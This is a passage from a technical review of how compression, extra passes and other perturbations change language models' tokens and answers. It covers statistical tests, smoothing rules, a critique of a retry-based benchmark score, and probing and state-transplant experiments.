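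| Parcae | 8 | 98–100% | 76–89% |

The range of 76–89% covers six models, including these last three. Huginn's state almost always settled, but its top token changed 1.4 to 1.7 times per token. Ouro 1.4B's state rarely settled, though its top token usually reached its final value immediately. A state can drift without changing the ranking if the drift mostly widens the margin. In Ouro, Parcae and a looped version of OLMo, 73% to 88% of the change in the probabilities came after the top token had stopped changing, and the margin kept growing.

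Quarter-size steps are a lenient test of convergence. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) counts a token as converged only when every later observed loop changes its state by less than 2%. By this test, tokens in the same text converged at different depths in Huginn, and later tokens sometimes converged in fewer loops than earlier ones. A single cut-off depth for a whole text would therefore stop some tokens too soon.

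Olszowiec and colleagues found that flip counts differed by less than 0.08 per token between the easiest and hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition questions. This suggests that extra flips don't reflect extra work, because harder problems should require more work. The exception was Huginn on plain arithmetic, where flips rose from 1.3 to 1.7 per token as the numbers grew from one digit to three. The last loop also lost some correct predictions. For 3% to 11% of prompt tokens, an earlier loop predicted the actual next token but the last loop did not.

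### Brief changes of answer in written reasoning

Written reasoning offers a longer series. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, stopped models after every sentence of their reasoning and made them answer at once. They did this by adding the marker that ends the reasoning and the opening of an answer, such as the start of a box for a number. The forced answers range from one given before any reasoning to one given after all of it. Changes between these answers are not strictly flips under a perturbation, because every step adds text to the input.

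A transient flip is a change of answer that reverses within three steps, as in the sequence C, B, C. Datta and colleagues found about three per trace on multiple-choice and numerical questions, with averages of 1.0 to 2.3 on multiple-choice questions and 3.4 to 5.8 on numerical ones. On three harder benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond, the averages were 6.5 to 7.1. Transient flips overlap when two answers alternate. The sequence C, B, C, B, C has three, because the answer also changes from B to C and back to B.

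Datta and colleagues attribute most of these flips to nearby wording rather than deliberate revision. That is plausible, since a model made to answer just after a sentence about option B may briefly favour B. Some flips may also be due to chance. In one task, the model sampled a new search query as its answer at every step, and two queries counted as different if their measured similarity was below 0.9. Sampling several queries at the same step would show how often they differ by chance.

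Datta and colleagues remove brief changes with a rule called hold-for-k. It accepts a new answer only after it has appeared for k consecutive steps, and keeps the previous accepted answer until then. On multiple-choice questions, the rule reduced Qwen3-4B's average number of switches per trace from 3.59 to 0.61.

### How smoothing can erase a real change

Hold-for-k removes short changes whatever their cause. With k = 3, it treats four possible traces as follows.

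| Answers after successive steps | Smoothed answers | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| C, C, C, B, C, C, C | C throughout | Removes a transient flip |
| C, C, C, D, D, D, D | C for five steps, then D | Keeps the change but dates it two steps late |
| C, C, C, C, C, D, D | C throughout | Erases the final change |
| C, D, D, D, D, D, D | D from the fourth step | May erase the first answer |

In the third trace, the model's actual answer is D, but the smoothed record ends with C. A model that notices an error while writing its last two sentences would produce this pattern. The fourth trace has the same problem at the start. If the smoothed record begins with the first answer that lasts three steps, it shows D throughout, even though the first sentence of reasoning changed the answer.

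In published figures, smoothing raised the share of Qwen3-14B traces with no switch from 18.2% to 27.3% on numerical questions and from 39.2% to 48.9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Some of the traces that lost all their switches probably left their first answer briefly and came back, which is the kind of change smoothing is meant to remove. Others may have ended on a different answer, and the totals don't separate the two groups.

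Smoothing also affects the paper's main claim, that models decide early. Datta and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B wrote an average of 760 more reasoning tokens after its last change of answer. The simple average over their four tasks is about 756 tokens with smoothing and 549 without it. If some of the late changes that smoothing removed were real, stopping at the smoothed decision point would miss them. The other headline figure, that answers changed in only 32% of cases, combines very different tasks. Without smoothing, the answer changed in 2% of traces when the model had to choose a tool and in 81% when it had to give a number.

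Comparing the first and last raw answers in every trace that the smoothed record marks as unchanged is a simple way to catch the worst errors. If the two differ, the answer did change, even if the new one lasted only briefly. This check doesn't show whether a change in the final sentences would have persisted. Testing that requires letting the model reason further before it answers.

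## From changed tokens to changed answers

Felicio divides the effect of compression into three steps: the probabilities move, some tokens change, and some final answers change. Flip rates and rank statistics describe the second step. Most users care about the third, and a count of changed tokens doesn't predict it well, because a single flip can change an answer completely or not at all.

### How one token redirects a text

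Suppose a shop has 3 boxes of 12 pencils and sells 6, and two runs have generated "The shop starts with". If one continues with "36" and the other with "3", the second may go on to produce "3 boxes of 12, which is 36 pencils". Both then subtract 6 and reach 30. If a flip instead turns "36" into "26", then "26" becomes part of the model's input, so the model will probably subtract 6 from 26 and give 20, even if the perturbation never changes another token.

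In Du and colleagues' comparison of BF16 and FP16, 24 of TinyLlama's 59 diverging pairs of GSM8K answers differed in length. The largest difference was 236 tokens, with answers capped at 256. Digits were over-represented eightfold among the flipped tokens, and changing a digit is more likely to alter a result than changing a connecting word.

### Why the answer often survives

TinyLlama wrote identical text in both formats on 41 of 100 GSM8K problems but gave the same final answer on 58, so 17 of the 59 diverging pairs reached the same number. Different text changed the result far less often in programming. Qwen2.5-3B wrote identical code for only 26.2% of the 164 HumanEval problems, but the pass/fail result was the same for 97.6%. Of the 121 problems with different code, only four switched between passing and failing.

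Part of this contrast comes from what counts as the same answer. Two programs that fail for unrelated reasons both count as failures, whereas two faulty calculations seldom end on the same number. TinyLlama's programs had the same pass-or-fail result on every HumanEval problem, although the code was identical on only 32% of them. A model that failed every problem would also show perfect agreement. An answer that stays the same under perturbation can also be wrong. In a separate test with a bare prompt, TinyLlama solved only 2.3% of 300 GSM8K problems.

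An answer can also stay the same when the model can reach it through different texts. Aviss ran the State Stream Transformer (SST) on the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions with one, two, three and four passes per token. It answered 60 questions correctly at all four settings, and for 53 of these it wrote four different texts. Aviss compares this with the 1 in 256 chance that four random guesses on a four-option question are all right, and concludes that the extra passes do useful computation. Random guessing is too weak a comparison, because a model that knows an answer should reach it under almost any mild disturbance. The 53 questions do show that different texts can lead to the same correct answer.

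### How equal accuracy can hide changed answers

When the same N questions are scored before and after a perturbation,

N × (new accuracy − old accuracy) = (wrong to right) − (right to wrong).

When a model is perturbed, some answers go from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. The number of answer flips is the sum of these two groups, plus any changes from one wrong answer to another. The change in accuracy depends only on the difference in size between the two groups, so accuracy can stay the same even when many answers flip.

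*TIVS* (Qiao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tests TinyLLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. Shuffling the order of the image features left its score on 64 yes-or-no questions at exactly 50, but four answers changed. With only two possible answers, every change switches between right and wrong, so two answers must have become right and two must have become wrong. On a set of 192 questions, storing the image features in 8 bits lowered the score from 152 to 151 but changed seven answers. Three became right and four became wrong.

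Changing the number format had a larger effect that was mostly invisible in overall accuracy. Qwen2.5-3B solved 27% of 100 GSM8K problems in BF16 and 28% in FP16, but its answers to 19 problems changed between right and wrong, with nine right only in BF16 and ten only in FP16. For Llama-3.2-3B, which solved 66% with its own chat format, only 2% of answers changed in this way. The models and prompt formats both differed, so this comparison doesn't show whether higher accuracy made the answers more stable.

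These counts also show how much a second attempt can add. Qwen2.5-3B solved 18 problems in both formats and 19 in only one. Counting a problem as solved if either run solves it gives an accuracy of 37%, nine points above the better single run. The extra points come from having two attempts and using the answer key to pick the right one, not from any improvement at mathematics.

### Similar flip rates with opposite effects

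Felicio compared two ways of pruning Gemma-3-4B. Magnitude pruning sets the smallest weights to zero. Wanda also uses the typical size of each weight's inputs to decide which weights to remove. At the same KL divergence on GSM8K (0.10 nats), the two methods flipped nearly the same share of tokens, but magnitude pruning lowered accuracy by 33.3 percentage points while Wanda raised it by 4.8.

The accuracy identity implies that magnitude pruning turned at least a third of all answers from right to wrong. The 4.8-point gain might be chance, but chance is a much less plausible explanation for the 38-point gap between the methods.

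The flip rate could miss this difference because Felicio measured it under teacher forcing. When a pruned model picks a wrong digit, the original digit replaces it before the next prediction, but a model generating its own answer has to continue from the error. The two pruned models may also have flipped different kinds of tokens or differed in how well they recovered from mistakes. Scoring the answers they generate without teacher forcing, question by question, and checking what kind of token diverged first would help separate these explanations.

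### How the State Stream Transformer earned its headline score

Aviss compares the SST with a baseline, the same Gemma model fine-tuned on the same data but without the stored state. The baseline gets one attempt at each question. The SST first answers every question with one pass per token, then retries the questions it still has wrong with two passes, then three, then four. A question counts as solved if any attempt is right.

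Aviss calls this procedure staged compute and treats the score as the model's capacity if the best depth were always chosen. The procedure needs the answer key to decide which questions to retry. Converting the published percentages into numbers of correct answers separates the effect of the retries from that of the new architecture.

| Benchmark | Questions | Baseline | SST, one pass | SST, best of up to four depths |
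|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 1,250 | 1,263 | 1,282 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 417 | 419 | 449 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 198 | 91 | 101 | 121 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 143 | 141 | 146 |

Across the four benchmarks, the one-pass SST solved 23 more questions than the baseline, and the retries added another 74. On GPQA-Diamond, the claimed gain is 15.15 percentage points, from 46.0% to 61.1%, or 30 questions. Ten of these come from the one-pass run and 20 from retries, of which 11 used two passes, two used three and seven used four.

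### What a change of batch size does to the same questions

Aviss also ran all 198 questions at each of the four depths. The original batches of ten took too long, so these runs used a faster batch configuration. The one-pass model solved 109 questions in this configuration, compared with 101 in batches of ten.

| One pass per token | Right in the faster configuration | Wrong in the faster configuration |
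|---|---|---|
| Right in batches of ten | 87 | 14 |
| Wrong in batches of ten | 22 | 75 |

On 36 questions, or 18% of the test, one run's answer was marked correct and the other's incorrect. Random variation between runs is an unlikely cause, because when Aviss generated answers to the same ten questions five times in a single configuration, every token was identical. Inconsistent marking is also unlikely, because the language model that marked the answers gave the same verdicts when it marked them again.

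The following calculation is not in Aviss's paper, but it needs only the published counts. If a question counts as solved when either one-pass run gets it right, the score is

87 + 14 + 22 = 123 of 198, or 62.1%.

Choosing the better of two runs with different batching solved 123 questions, two more than the 121 (61.1%) credited to choosing the best of up to four depths. Of the 97 questions that the one-pass model got wrong in batches of ten, one retry with different batching solved 22, while up to three retries with deeper computation solved 20. The batch comparison also took less computation. Running every question twice with one pass takes two passes per token, while the staged procedure took an average of 4.98 per question across all its attempts combined.

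### What is left of the claimed gain

The headline gain is weak evidence that extra passes add reasoning capacity. Twenty of the 30 questions gained came from retries, and changing the batch size, which should not affect performance on science questions, produced a similar gain. The difference between 123 and 121 is too small to show that changing the batch size works better than adding passes.

The extra passes may still have solved some questions through better computation, and the batch change may have solved different ones. Comparing the two lists of newly solved questions would show how much they overlap. If most of the 20 also appear among the 22, any second attempt probably had a good chance of solving them.

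Aviss anticipates the objection that staged compute resembles pass@k, which counts a question as solved if any of k random samples is right. Aviss replies that pass@k draws repeated samples from one distribution, whereas the model performs a different computation at each new depth. The attempts do arise differently, but having several of them is still an advantage. The two one-pass runs involved no random sampling either, and crediting the better answer still raised the score by 14 to 22 questions.

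Aviss also cites earlier work, including Fu and colleagues' study of extra passes, that scored looped models by choosing the best depth for each question. This score is a valid upper limit on what perfect depth selection could achieve, but comparing it with a baseline that gets only one attempt is unfair. The baseline's score would probably rise too if it were run in several batch configurations and the best result were chosen for each question.

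The one-pass SST still solved ten more GPQA-Diamond questions than the baseline when both ran in batches of ten. This part of the gain doesn't depend on retries, but it is only slightly larger than the eight-question difference between the SST's two one-pass scores. The one-pass SST solved two more questions than the baseline on MATH-500 and two fewer on HumanEval.

### Testing paired answers

The usual test for two runs on the same questions is the exact McNemar test. Let b be the number of answers that went from right to wrong and c the number that went from wrong to right. If neither run is better, each of these n = b + c questions is equally likely to have gone either way, like a coin toss. With m as the smaller of b and c, the two-sided p-value is

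p = 2 × Σ C(n, i) / 2^n, for i = 0 to m,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i questions from n. If the result exceeds 1, it counts as 1.

| Comparison | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, BF16 to FP16, 100 problems | 9 | 10 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, BF16 with and without the output-layer repair, 600 problems | 34 | 30 | 0.71 |
| SST, one pass, batches of ten to the faster configuration | 14 | 22 | 0.24 |
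| SST, one pass to four, same configuration | 36 | 12 | 0.0007 |

The p-value measures whether the changes lean in one direction, not how many there are. Aviss reports a p-value of 0.24 and correctly concludes that there is no evidence that either batch configuration is more accurate. This doesn't mean that the two runs agree, so the number of changes, 36 of 198, needs to appear beside the p-value.

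The test also shows how uncertain the SST's ten-question lead over the baseline is. Suppose that on 36 questions one model was right and the other wrong, 36 being the number of SST answers that switched between right and wrong when the batching changed. A lead of ten would then mean a split of 23 to 13, with p about 0.13. Two separately trained models might well differ on more questions, which would make the same lead weaker evidence.

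McNemar's test is not valid for comparing a first attempt with the best of several, because a procedure that retries only wrong answers can gain correct answers but never lose them. The staged retries gained 20 and lost none, which gives a p-value of about 0.000002. Retrying the same failures with different batching gained 22 and lost none, which gives an even smaller p-value and would wrongly imply that changing the batch size improves scientific reasoning.

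It also assumes that the questions are independent. Qiao and colleagues used 192 questions about only 32 images, so they calculated uncertainty by resampling whole images. Across three shuffles of the image features, the average change in accuracy was −0.17 points, with a 95% interval from −3.47 to 3.30. The same approach suits questions that share a passage or were generated from one template.

### The losses at four passes

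The comparison between one pass and four doesn't have the retry problem, because every question gets one attempt at each depth and every result counts. The model answered 109 questions correctly with one pass, 93 with two, 94 with three and 85 with four. From one pass to four, it lost 36 correct answers and gained 12. Its four-pass score was also below the baseline's 91.

Correctness changed on 48 questions between one pass and four, only about a third more than the 36 that changed between the two batch configurations. But using four passes for every token made this model worse on this test, because 36 of the 48 changes were losses and only 12 were gains. If the four-pass run had been just another noisy version of the one-pass run, gains and losses should have been about equal, and a split this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand comparisons.

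Some of the answers may have been lost because the text broke down rather than because the model chose a different option. Aviss found repetitive loops in 26 of the 198 four-pass answers, compared with six of the one-pass answers. The share of repeated sentences rose from 11.2% to 17.0%. Results for each question would show how many of the 36 lost answers ended in a loop.

The 12 gains are close to what chance would produce. Four passes made 33% of the previously right answers wrong. If the same share of the 89 wrong answers had changed to another option at random, about ten would have become correct. This estimate is crude because wrong answers tend to change more easily and some texts may never have given an option.

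### Choosing the depth without the answer key

Aviss also tried to predict when another pass would turn a correct answer wrong, using a small network that takes the hidden state at the first generated token and outputs whether to stop. With this predictor, the SST solved 117 of the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions, and every answer that was right with one pass stayed right.

That score doesn't measure performance on new questions, because the training labels came from the same test. In a stricter check, Aviss left out each of the 48 questions on which the model should stop in turn, trained a new predictor on the rest, and tested it on the question left out. These predictors were right on 29 of the 48 questions (60%). A predictor that ignored the question and predicted "stop" as often as the original did would have been right on 37%. The first hidden state may therefore contain some usable information,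 but much less than the headline score suggests.

Some labels may also reflect batching rather than the extra pass. The labels mark a question as one to stop on if the staged procedure solved it and the full run, with one more pass, got it wrong. But these two results came from different batch configurations, and changing the configuration alone had turned 14 correct one-pass answers into wrong ones. Running both depths in the same configuration would remove this problem.

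A direct test of the depth claim would run the one-pass SST in four batch configurations as a control for the four depths. Each side would get four attempts at every question, and a question would count as solved if any attempt was correct. McNemar's test could then compare the two sets of solved questions, since each side could solve questions the other missed. If the four depths solved clearly more questions, the number of attempts would no longer explain the gain.

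## Telling an unstable answer from a revised one

Six tests help show whether a changed answer was unstable or revised: a random disturbance of equal size, a comparison with the margin, persistence, a transplant of internal states, the direction of correctness, and prediction on new questions. The random disturbance, persistence and transplant tests can be applied to a single flip, but the other three need many flips.

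### What a random control can miss

If random vectors of the same length change an answer as often as the real perturbation does, the flip is evidence of instability. If they change it less often, the result is harder to interpret, because most of a random vector has little effect on the output. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates that 86% to 94% of a random disturbance's squared length lies in directions that don't affect the output. The component that does affect it has only 24% to 37% of the full length. The real perturbation can therefore change the answer more often than random vectors do simply because more of it lies in directions that affect the output.

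Random directions can have effects of their own, as they do in the models that grade text. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) tried to raise or lower a model's score for SOCIAL, a category of story event. At one strength, a random direction lowered the score by 6.6 percentage points. The chosen directions still moved it by +23.7 and −17.8 points relative to the random one, but the comparison used only one random direction. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), random vectors pushed some larger Qwen models noticeably towards English.

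Drawing several random vectors shows how much their effects on the new token's logit vary. If the real perturbation were no different from 19 random vectors, it would raise that logit more than all of them only 5% of the time.

The effect of a perturbation also depends on where it is made. One in the middle of the reasoning can change everything that follows, while one made after the answer has begun often changes only the answer's wording. *Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping* (2026) perturbs the hidden state at the end of the written reasoning, just before the answer. This shows how stable the model's conclusion is, but it can't detect a revision that happened earlier in the reasoning.

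### Do flips reveal more than the margin?

A flip requires a rival token to close the top token's margin, so answers with small margins flip more often under any disturbance. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) tested whether flips provide any further information about which answers are right. They disturbed the images given to image classifiers, not the classifiers' internal computation.

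The method applies six mild changes to each image: a two-degree rotation, more brightness, more contrast, faint noise, slight blur and JPEG compression. Label stability is the share of these changes that leave the predicted label the same. Confidence deviation is the average change in the highest probability. The consistency score is the average of label stability and 1 minus confidence deviation. If five of the six changes keep the label and confidence moves by 0.1 on average, the score is (0.833 + 0.9) / 2, or about 0.87.

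Their main theoretical result is a condition under which these scores are redundant. Both scores are calculated from the original logits and the shifts that the six changes cause. If, among images with the same original logits, the shifts are unrelated to whether the prediction is right, then no error detector that uses the scores can beat the best detector based on the original logits alone.

Suppose a right and a wrong prediction have identical logits, with a margin of 1 nat. If the six perturbations shift both sets of logits by similar amounts, both predictions flip about equally often, and the flips don't show which one is wrong. Flips help identify wrong predictions only if their logits tend to shift differently from those of right ones.

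Kalita and Singh then measured how well each score separates correct predictions from wrong ones. The table gives the AUROC, which is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen correct prediction above a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Score | Pretrained convolutional networks | Pretrained vision transformers | Networks trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
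| Highest probability | 0.876 | 0.891 | 0.920 |
| Margin | 0.874 | 0.895 | 0.921 |
| Consistency score | 0.819 | 0.855 | 0.904 |
| Label stability | 0.700 | 0.707 | 0.781 |

The highest probability needs no computation beyond the prediction itself, while the consistency score made the pretrained convolutional networks 8 to 15 times slower and still performed worse. Among predictions with at least 90% confidence, label stability was no better than guessing, with a score of 0.508.

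A direct test of the redundancy condition led to the same conclusion. Kalita and Singh sorted images into ten groups by margin and checked whether the size of the logit shift separated correct from incorrect predictions within each group. The average AUROC was 0.515. Adding the shift size and label stability to a predictor that already used the margin raised its AUROC by only 0.003.

### When flips do reveal more

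The redundancy condition can fail when something has distorted the original confidence. On images with added noise, the networks were far too confident, and the consistency score beat the margin by 0.05 to 0.11. Blur alone reached an AUROC of 0.878, compared with 0.753 for the margin. Blurring removes some of the noise, so a prediction that changes after blurring probably depended on that noise.

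A predictor that combined consistency with confidence gained little unless it had trained on similar damage. It gained 0.067 on one type of noise after training on other types of noise, but only 0.009 after training on clean images and 0.002 after training on every kind of corruption except noise.

Flips also helped detect adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to make the model confidently wrong. At the smallest attack strength, the consistency score separated clean from attacked images with an AUROC of 0.83. The model's highest probability had an AUROC of only 0.37, worse than guessing, because the attack raises confidence. At twice that strength, an attacker who also tried to keep the prediction stable under perturbation cut the consistency score's AUROC to 0.09. But only 6% of these attacks still changed the model's prediction, compared with 98% of ordinary attacks.

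A stable prediction can also be wrong for a systematic reason. When Kalita and Singh removed 98% of the bird and cat images from a training set, the resulting model recognised only 9% of birds and cats. Yet its predicted labels for these images stayed the same under 82% of the mild changes.

### How far this carries to language models

The theory applies to any set of logits and any source of shifts, but one of its formulas is useless for a large vocabulary. It guarantees no flip if the margin exceeds √2 times the Euclidean norm of the logit shifts. If every logit shifts up or down by 0.03 nats, that threshold is 0.13 nats for ten image classes and 13.4 nats for 100,000 tokens. A better measure for language models is the largest gain that any other high-ranking token makes on the top token.

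The experimental finding is less certain to carry over. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025) found something similar in models that answer questions about images. Stability under changes to the image correlated with stability under changes to the wording, mostly because both followed the model's confidence.

A closer counterpart is *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability* (2025), which pushes the final hidden state in the direction that most quickly lowers each answer token's probability and uses the resulting changes to estimate whether the answer is right. The redundancy condition limits what this can add. A vocabulary has far more tokens than the hidden state has dimensions, so the full set of logits normally determines the hidden state and therefore the effect of the push. The method can still beat the margin, which uses only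 two logits, but not an ideal predictor that uses all of them. This limit doesn't apply to disturbances at earlier layers.

*Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* predicted which rewordings would turn a right answer from Qwen3-32B wrong. The margin alone did this with an AUROC of 0.869, and adding the size of the hidden-state change and its growth through the layers raised this to 0.907. This is compatible with the image results because the paper predicted the flips themselves, which depend on the shifts by definition, while Kalita and Singh asked whether flips indicate that the original answer was wrong.

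The margin test compares flip rates at equal margins. Suppose that, among positions with margins of 1 to 2 nats, random disturbances flip 2% of top tokens and an extra pass flips 15%. Small margins can't explain the difference. But the extra pass may just have shifted the logits more, so the random disturbances should change the probabilities by the same amount overall as the extra pass does.

Kalita and Singh's no-flip certificate can also save work. To apply it to a language model, an experimenter could take one position from each of 99 calibration prompts and record the largest gain by any rival token under the disturbance. The 95th smallest of these gains is the threshold. If a new prompt comes from the same source, the chance that its margin exceeds the threshold and its top token still flips is at most 5%. In the image tests, the 5% version certified 23% of predictions, and 0.02% of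 all predictions were both certified and flipped.

### Persistence under harmless changes

If a new top token stays on top in later passes, noise that varies between passes is unlikely to have caused it. The token may still depend on an irrelevant detail that stays the same in every pass, such as the order of the answer options. A stricter test is to change that detail and check whether the token stays on top.

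*Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* examined 32 reworded questions that Qwen got wrong in at least one of four option orders, although it answered the original wording correctly in all four. Qwen got 28 of them wrong in only one order and none wrong in all four. Repeating the same run would have made each failure look permanent, since greedy decoding gives the same result every time.

### Where two runs part

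Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, tried to find where in the network an answer goes wrong. They used 677 pairs, each made up of a school mathematics problem and a variant that differed only in the characters' names or in the format of numbers, such as "$5" and "5 dollars". They counted a flip when a model solved the original but not the variant.

They used the logit lens to find the first layer where the top token differed between the two versions. They then copied hidden states from the original run into the failed run, one layer at a time, at the positions where the texts differed. In a separate test, they removed single attention or feedforward steps. They applied both interventions to 60 failures per model.

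| | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that went from right to wrong | 45.1% | 33.5% | 28.8% |
| First differing layer, flipped pairs | 9.1 | 13.0 | 17.2 |
| First differing layer, other pairs | 11.6 | 14.7 | 19.5 |
| Failures repaired by copying states | 3 of 60 | 43 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Failures repaired by removing a feedforward step | 21 of 60 | 46 of 60 | 29 of 60 |

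Han and colleagues found that flipped pairs diverged about two layers earlier on average than unflipped pairs, but the layer where a pair first differed predicted flips only weakly, with AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.61. They also measured how often the difference between the two predictions grew from one layer to the next. This measure predicted flips better for Mistral (0.68) and Llama (0.59), but not for Qwen (0.56).

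They conclude that failures in Llama pass through a narrow part of the network, while those in Mistral and Qwen are spread out. The Qwen results are hard to interpret this way. Copying the original states into all the changed positions at an early layer should nearly restore the original problem, but it never worked. This may be because "$5" and "5 dollars" can split into different numbers of tokens, which makes it hard to match positions.

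The repairs from removing steps may be partly due to chance. A failure counted as repaired if removing any one of Qwen's 28 feedforward steps gave the right answer, and on average only 2.15 of the 28 did. If the right answer was nearly tied with the wrong one, many disturbances could restore it. Han and colleagues had no random control to show how many repairs to expect from 28 arbitrary attempts.

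Their study also differs from a perturbation test because it changes the wording of the input. The two runs process different text from the first layer, so the first layer where their top tokens differ is not where the difference began. The method suits internal perturbations better, since the input stays the same and all positions match.

### Transplanting an internal state

In a stronger test, the experimenter predicts which answer should appear. The experimenter alters the problem so that it has a different answer, runs the model on the altered version, and copies an internal state from that run into a run on the original. If the model now gives the altered problem's answer, the copied state carried information about that problem. A random disturbance can also change an answer, but there is little reason to expect it to produce that one.

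Cheng and Zhang (2026) did this in *Not All Thinking Is Created Equal* with small four-layer models trained from scratch. Each problem lists statements of the form "A is B", and the model must choose which of two candidates follows from a starting item through a chain of these statements. The models were trained on chains of three to six steps and tested on chains of seven to twelve.

Cheng and Zhang's main model first computes six internal vectors, each from the one before. It then answers using only these vectors, not the problem text. They altered a problem by swapping the endpoints of two statements, one on the correct chain and one on a decoy chain. The names and the number of links to each item stayed the same, but the other candidate became correct. They then replaced one of the six vectors with its counterpart from the altered problem and let the model compute the rest.

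With eight-step chains altered at the fourth step, the transplant switched many answers to the altered problem's, with a peak increase of 69.9% over the baseline. There are only two candidate answers, so scrambling the vector could also have produced the altered answer about half the time. If the increase is in percentage points, it is too large for scrambling to explain.

The timing is further evidence that the model follows the chain as it computes successive vectors. Changes near the start of the chain took effect through early vectors, while changes further along took effect only through later ones. A control model that processed six identical filler tokens instead of passing vectors forward showed no such pattern.

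Cheng and Zhang also reduced the main model's repeated computation to eight of its 20 attention and feedforward components. The transplant still worked, with a peak increase of 63.9%. When they used eight random components instead, the effect largely disappeared.

This is the strongest evidence of meaningful change among the studies discussed here, because the new answer follows from a specific change to the problem. But the models were tiny, the task was artificial, and the main model had to rely on its internal vectors. The pattern was less clear in a second model that, like ordinary language models, could still read the problem while answering.

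Transplanting states between runs has had smaller effects in pretrained models. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) copied states between runs on two versions of a prompt. This recovered 16.2% of the difference in output probabilities, measured by KL divergence, in Gemma-4-E4B and 19.3% in an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Across the sets of positions tested, recovery was about 2.3 to 8.1 times that from copying the same number of randomly chosen tokens. The copied states therefore affected the output but did not account for most of the difference.

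A transplant also needs a control for the answer itself, because the copied state might contain only "choose option B". *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* tested this on 37 failures. Shifting one attention output towards its value for the original wording repaired 16 of them (43%). Shifts taken from other questions with the same correct letter worked in 10 of 148 attempts (7%), and random shifts worked in none of 148, so the useful shift contained more than the letter.

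Even a successful intervention doesn't prove that the model normally works this way. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, studied models that reason through internal vectors instead of written steps. On arithmetic, they identified the directions that most affected the model's error and compared them with the same number of random directions. Amplifying either set flipped a similar number of answers. Removing the identified directions lowered accuracy in every model, but removing the random ones had almost no effect. Strong amplification can therefore flip answers through directions the model doesn't depend on. Aswal and colleagues treat an effect on behaviour as necessary but not sufficient evidence of a mechanism.

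### Did the answers improve?

If extra computation revises answers usefully, corrections should outnumber new errors. By chance alone, two runs that differ only by harmless rounding should gain and lose about the same number of right answers, but a disturbance that replaces answers at random will usually cause more losses than gains. For example, suppose a model gets 100 of 200 four-option questions right, and a disturbance replaces a random 12% of its answers with another option. On average, the model loses 12 right answers and gains four.

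Counting changes in only one direction can't distinguish unstable answers from revised ones. Han and colleagues report that Mistral lost the right answer on 45.1% of all pairs, but not how many answers went from wrong to right. If many did, the answers were mostly unstable, and if few did, the rewording made the problems harder for the model.

Whether the new answer is correct also doesn't show whether the change was a revision. In Cheng and Zhang's transplants, the redirected answer was wrong for the problem in the prompt, but it followed from the copied state. A swap between two nearly tied answers can also produce the right one by luck. An excess of corrections across many questions is good evidence that a perturbation helps, but it doesn't show which corrections were revisions.

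### Predicting changes on new questions

If a rule built on some questions predicts flips on others, the flips aren't purely random. But instability is predictable too, since small margins predict many flips. A useful predictor must therefore do better than simple measures such as the margin. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) applies a similar standard to predicting correct answers from hidden states. It tests whether hidden states add predictive information beyond answer length and token confidence, evaluates on held-out questions, and compares right and wrong answers to the same question so that difficulty can't explain the result.

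The same standard applies to Aviss's halting probe, the small network that predicts when another pass through the State Stream Transformer (SST) would make a correct answer wrong. Aviss first tried a simpler signal, the size of the hidden-state change, but across 1,536 positions and eight passes, small and large changes were about equally likely to come before a pass that helped or one that hurt. A predictor that used the whole hidden state could detect whether the computation had settled, but not whether another pass would make the answer wrong, because some answers stayed correct while the state was still changing.

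Aviss therefore trained the probe to predict directly whether another pass would spoil the answer, using the hidden state at layer 15. The training data contained 68 cases from 48 questions where the model should stop, and 289 cases where it could safely continue.

The training set included all 121 questions that the SST had solved at some depth when it retried its failures. The SST solved none of the other 77 at any depth, so the probe had no right answers to lose on them. Its record of losing no right answers therefore comes entirely from questions used in training.

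When Aviss left questions out of training, the probes correctly output "stop" for 29 of the 48 (60%). The original probe output "stop" in 37.3% of all 357 cases, and guessing "stop" at that rate would do as well only about once in a thousand tries.

The 37.3% base rate may be too low, because it comes from a probe that was trained on all the questions. On unfamiliar questions, a probe might output "stop" more often even when it is safe to continue. Measuring this would require leaving the safe questions out of training as well, which Aviss did not do. If the probes also output "stop" for 60% of those, they would have no predictive value.

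A probe at layer 7 detected 33 of 45 held-out cases (73%), more than the one at layer 15, but its p-value was 0.114. That p-value implies a base rate of nearly two thirds, so the high detection rate mostly reflects how often the probe output "stop".

Aviss also chose layer 15 partly because it passed the held-out test. Held-out results are available for three other layers, and none was significantly better than its base rate. The layer 15 result would remain significant after a correction for testing four layers, but it needs confirmation on new questions.

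A later analysis appears to do better, but its test questions were not fully held out. Aviss found that the probe needed 107 of the 5,376 numbers in the hidden state, and a simpler probe using only these detected 39 of 48 held-out cases (81%). Aviss had chosen the 107 numbers with a probe trained on all 48 questions, so each held-out question had already influenced the choice.

The probe may detect a real sign that an answer is fragile. To show that the probe adds something new, Aviss would need to compare it with a predictor that uses the margin at the first token.

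### Three invented flips

Suppose a model must add 27 and 46, and each number is a single token. The correct answer is 73, but in the reference run the model omits the carry and answers "63". An extra pass then changes the top token in one of three ways. For the transplant, the experimenter copies the state from a run on 27 + 56, whose sum is 83, into the original run.

| Test | Near-tie swap | Deep winner that reverts | Deep winner that persists |
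|---|---|---|---|
| New top token | "73", ranked 2nd | "71", ranked 30th | "73", ranked 30th |
| Its distance behind "63" before the pass | 0.05 nats | 4 nats | 4 nats |
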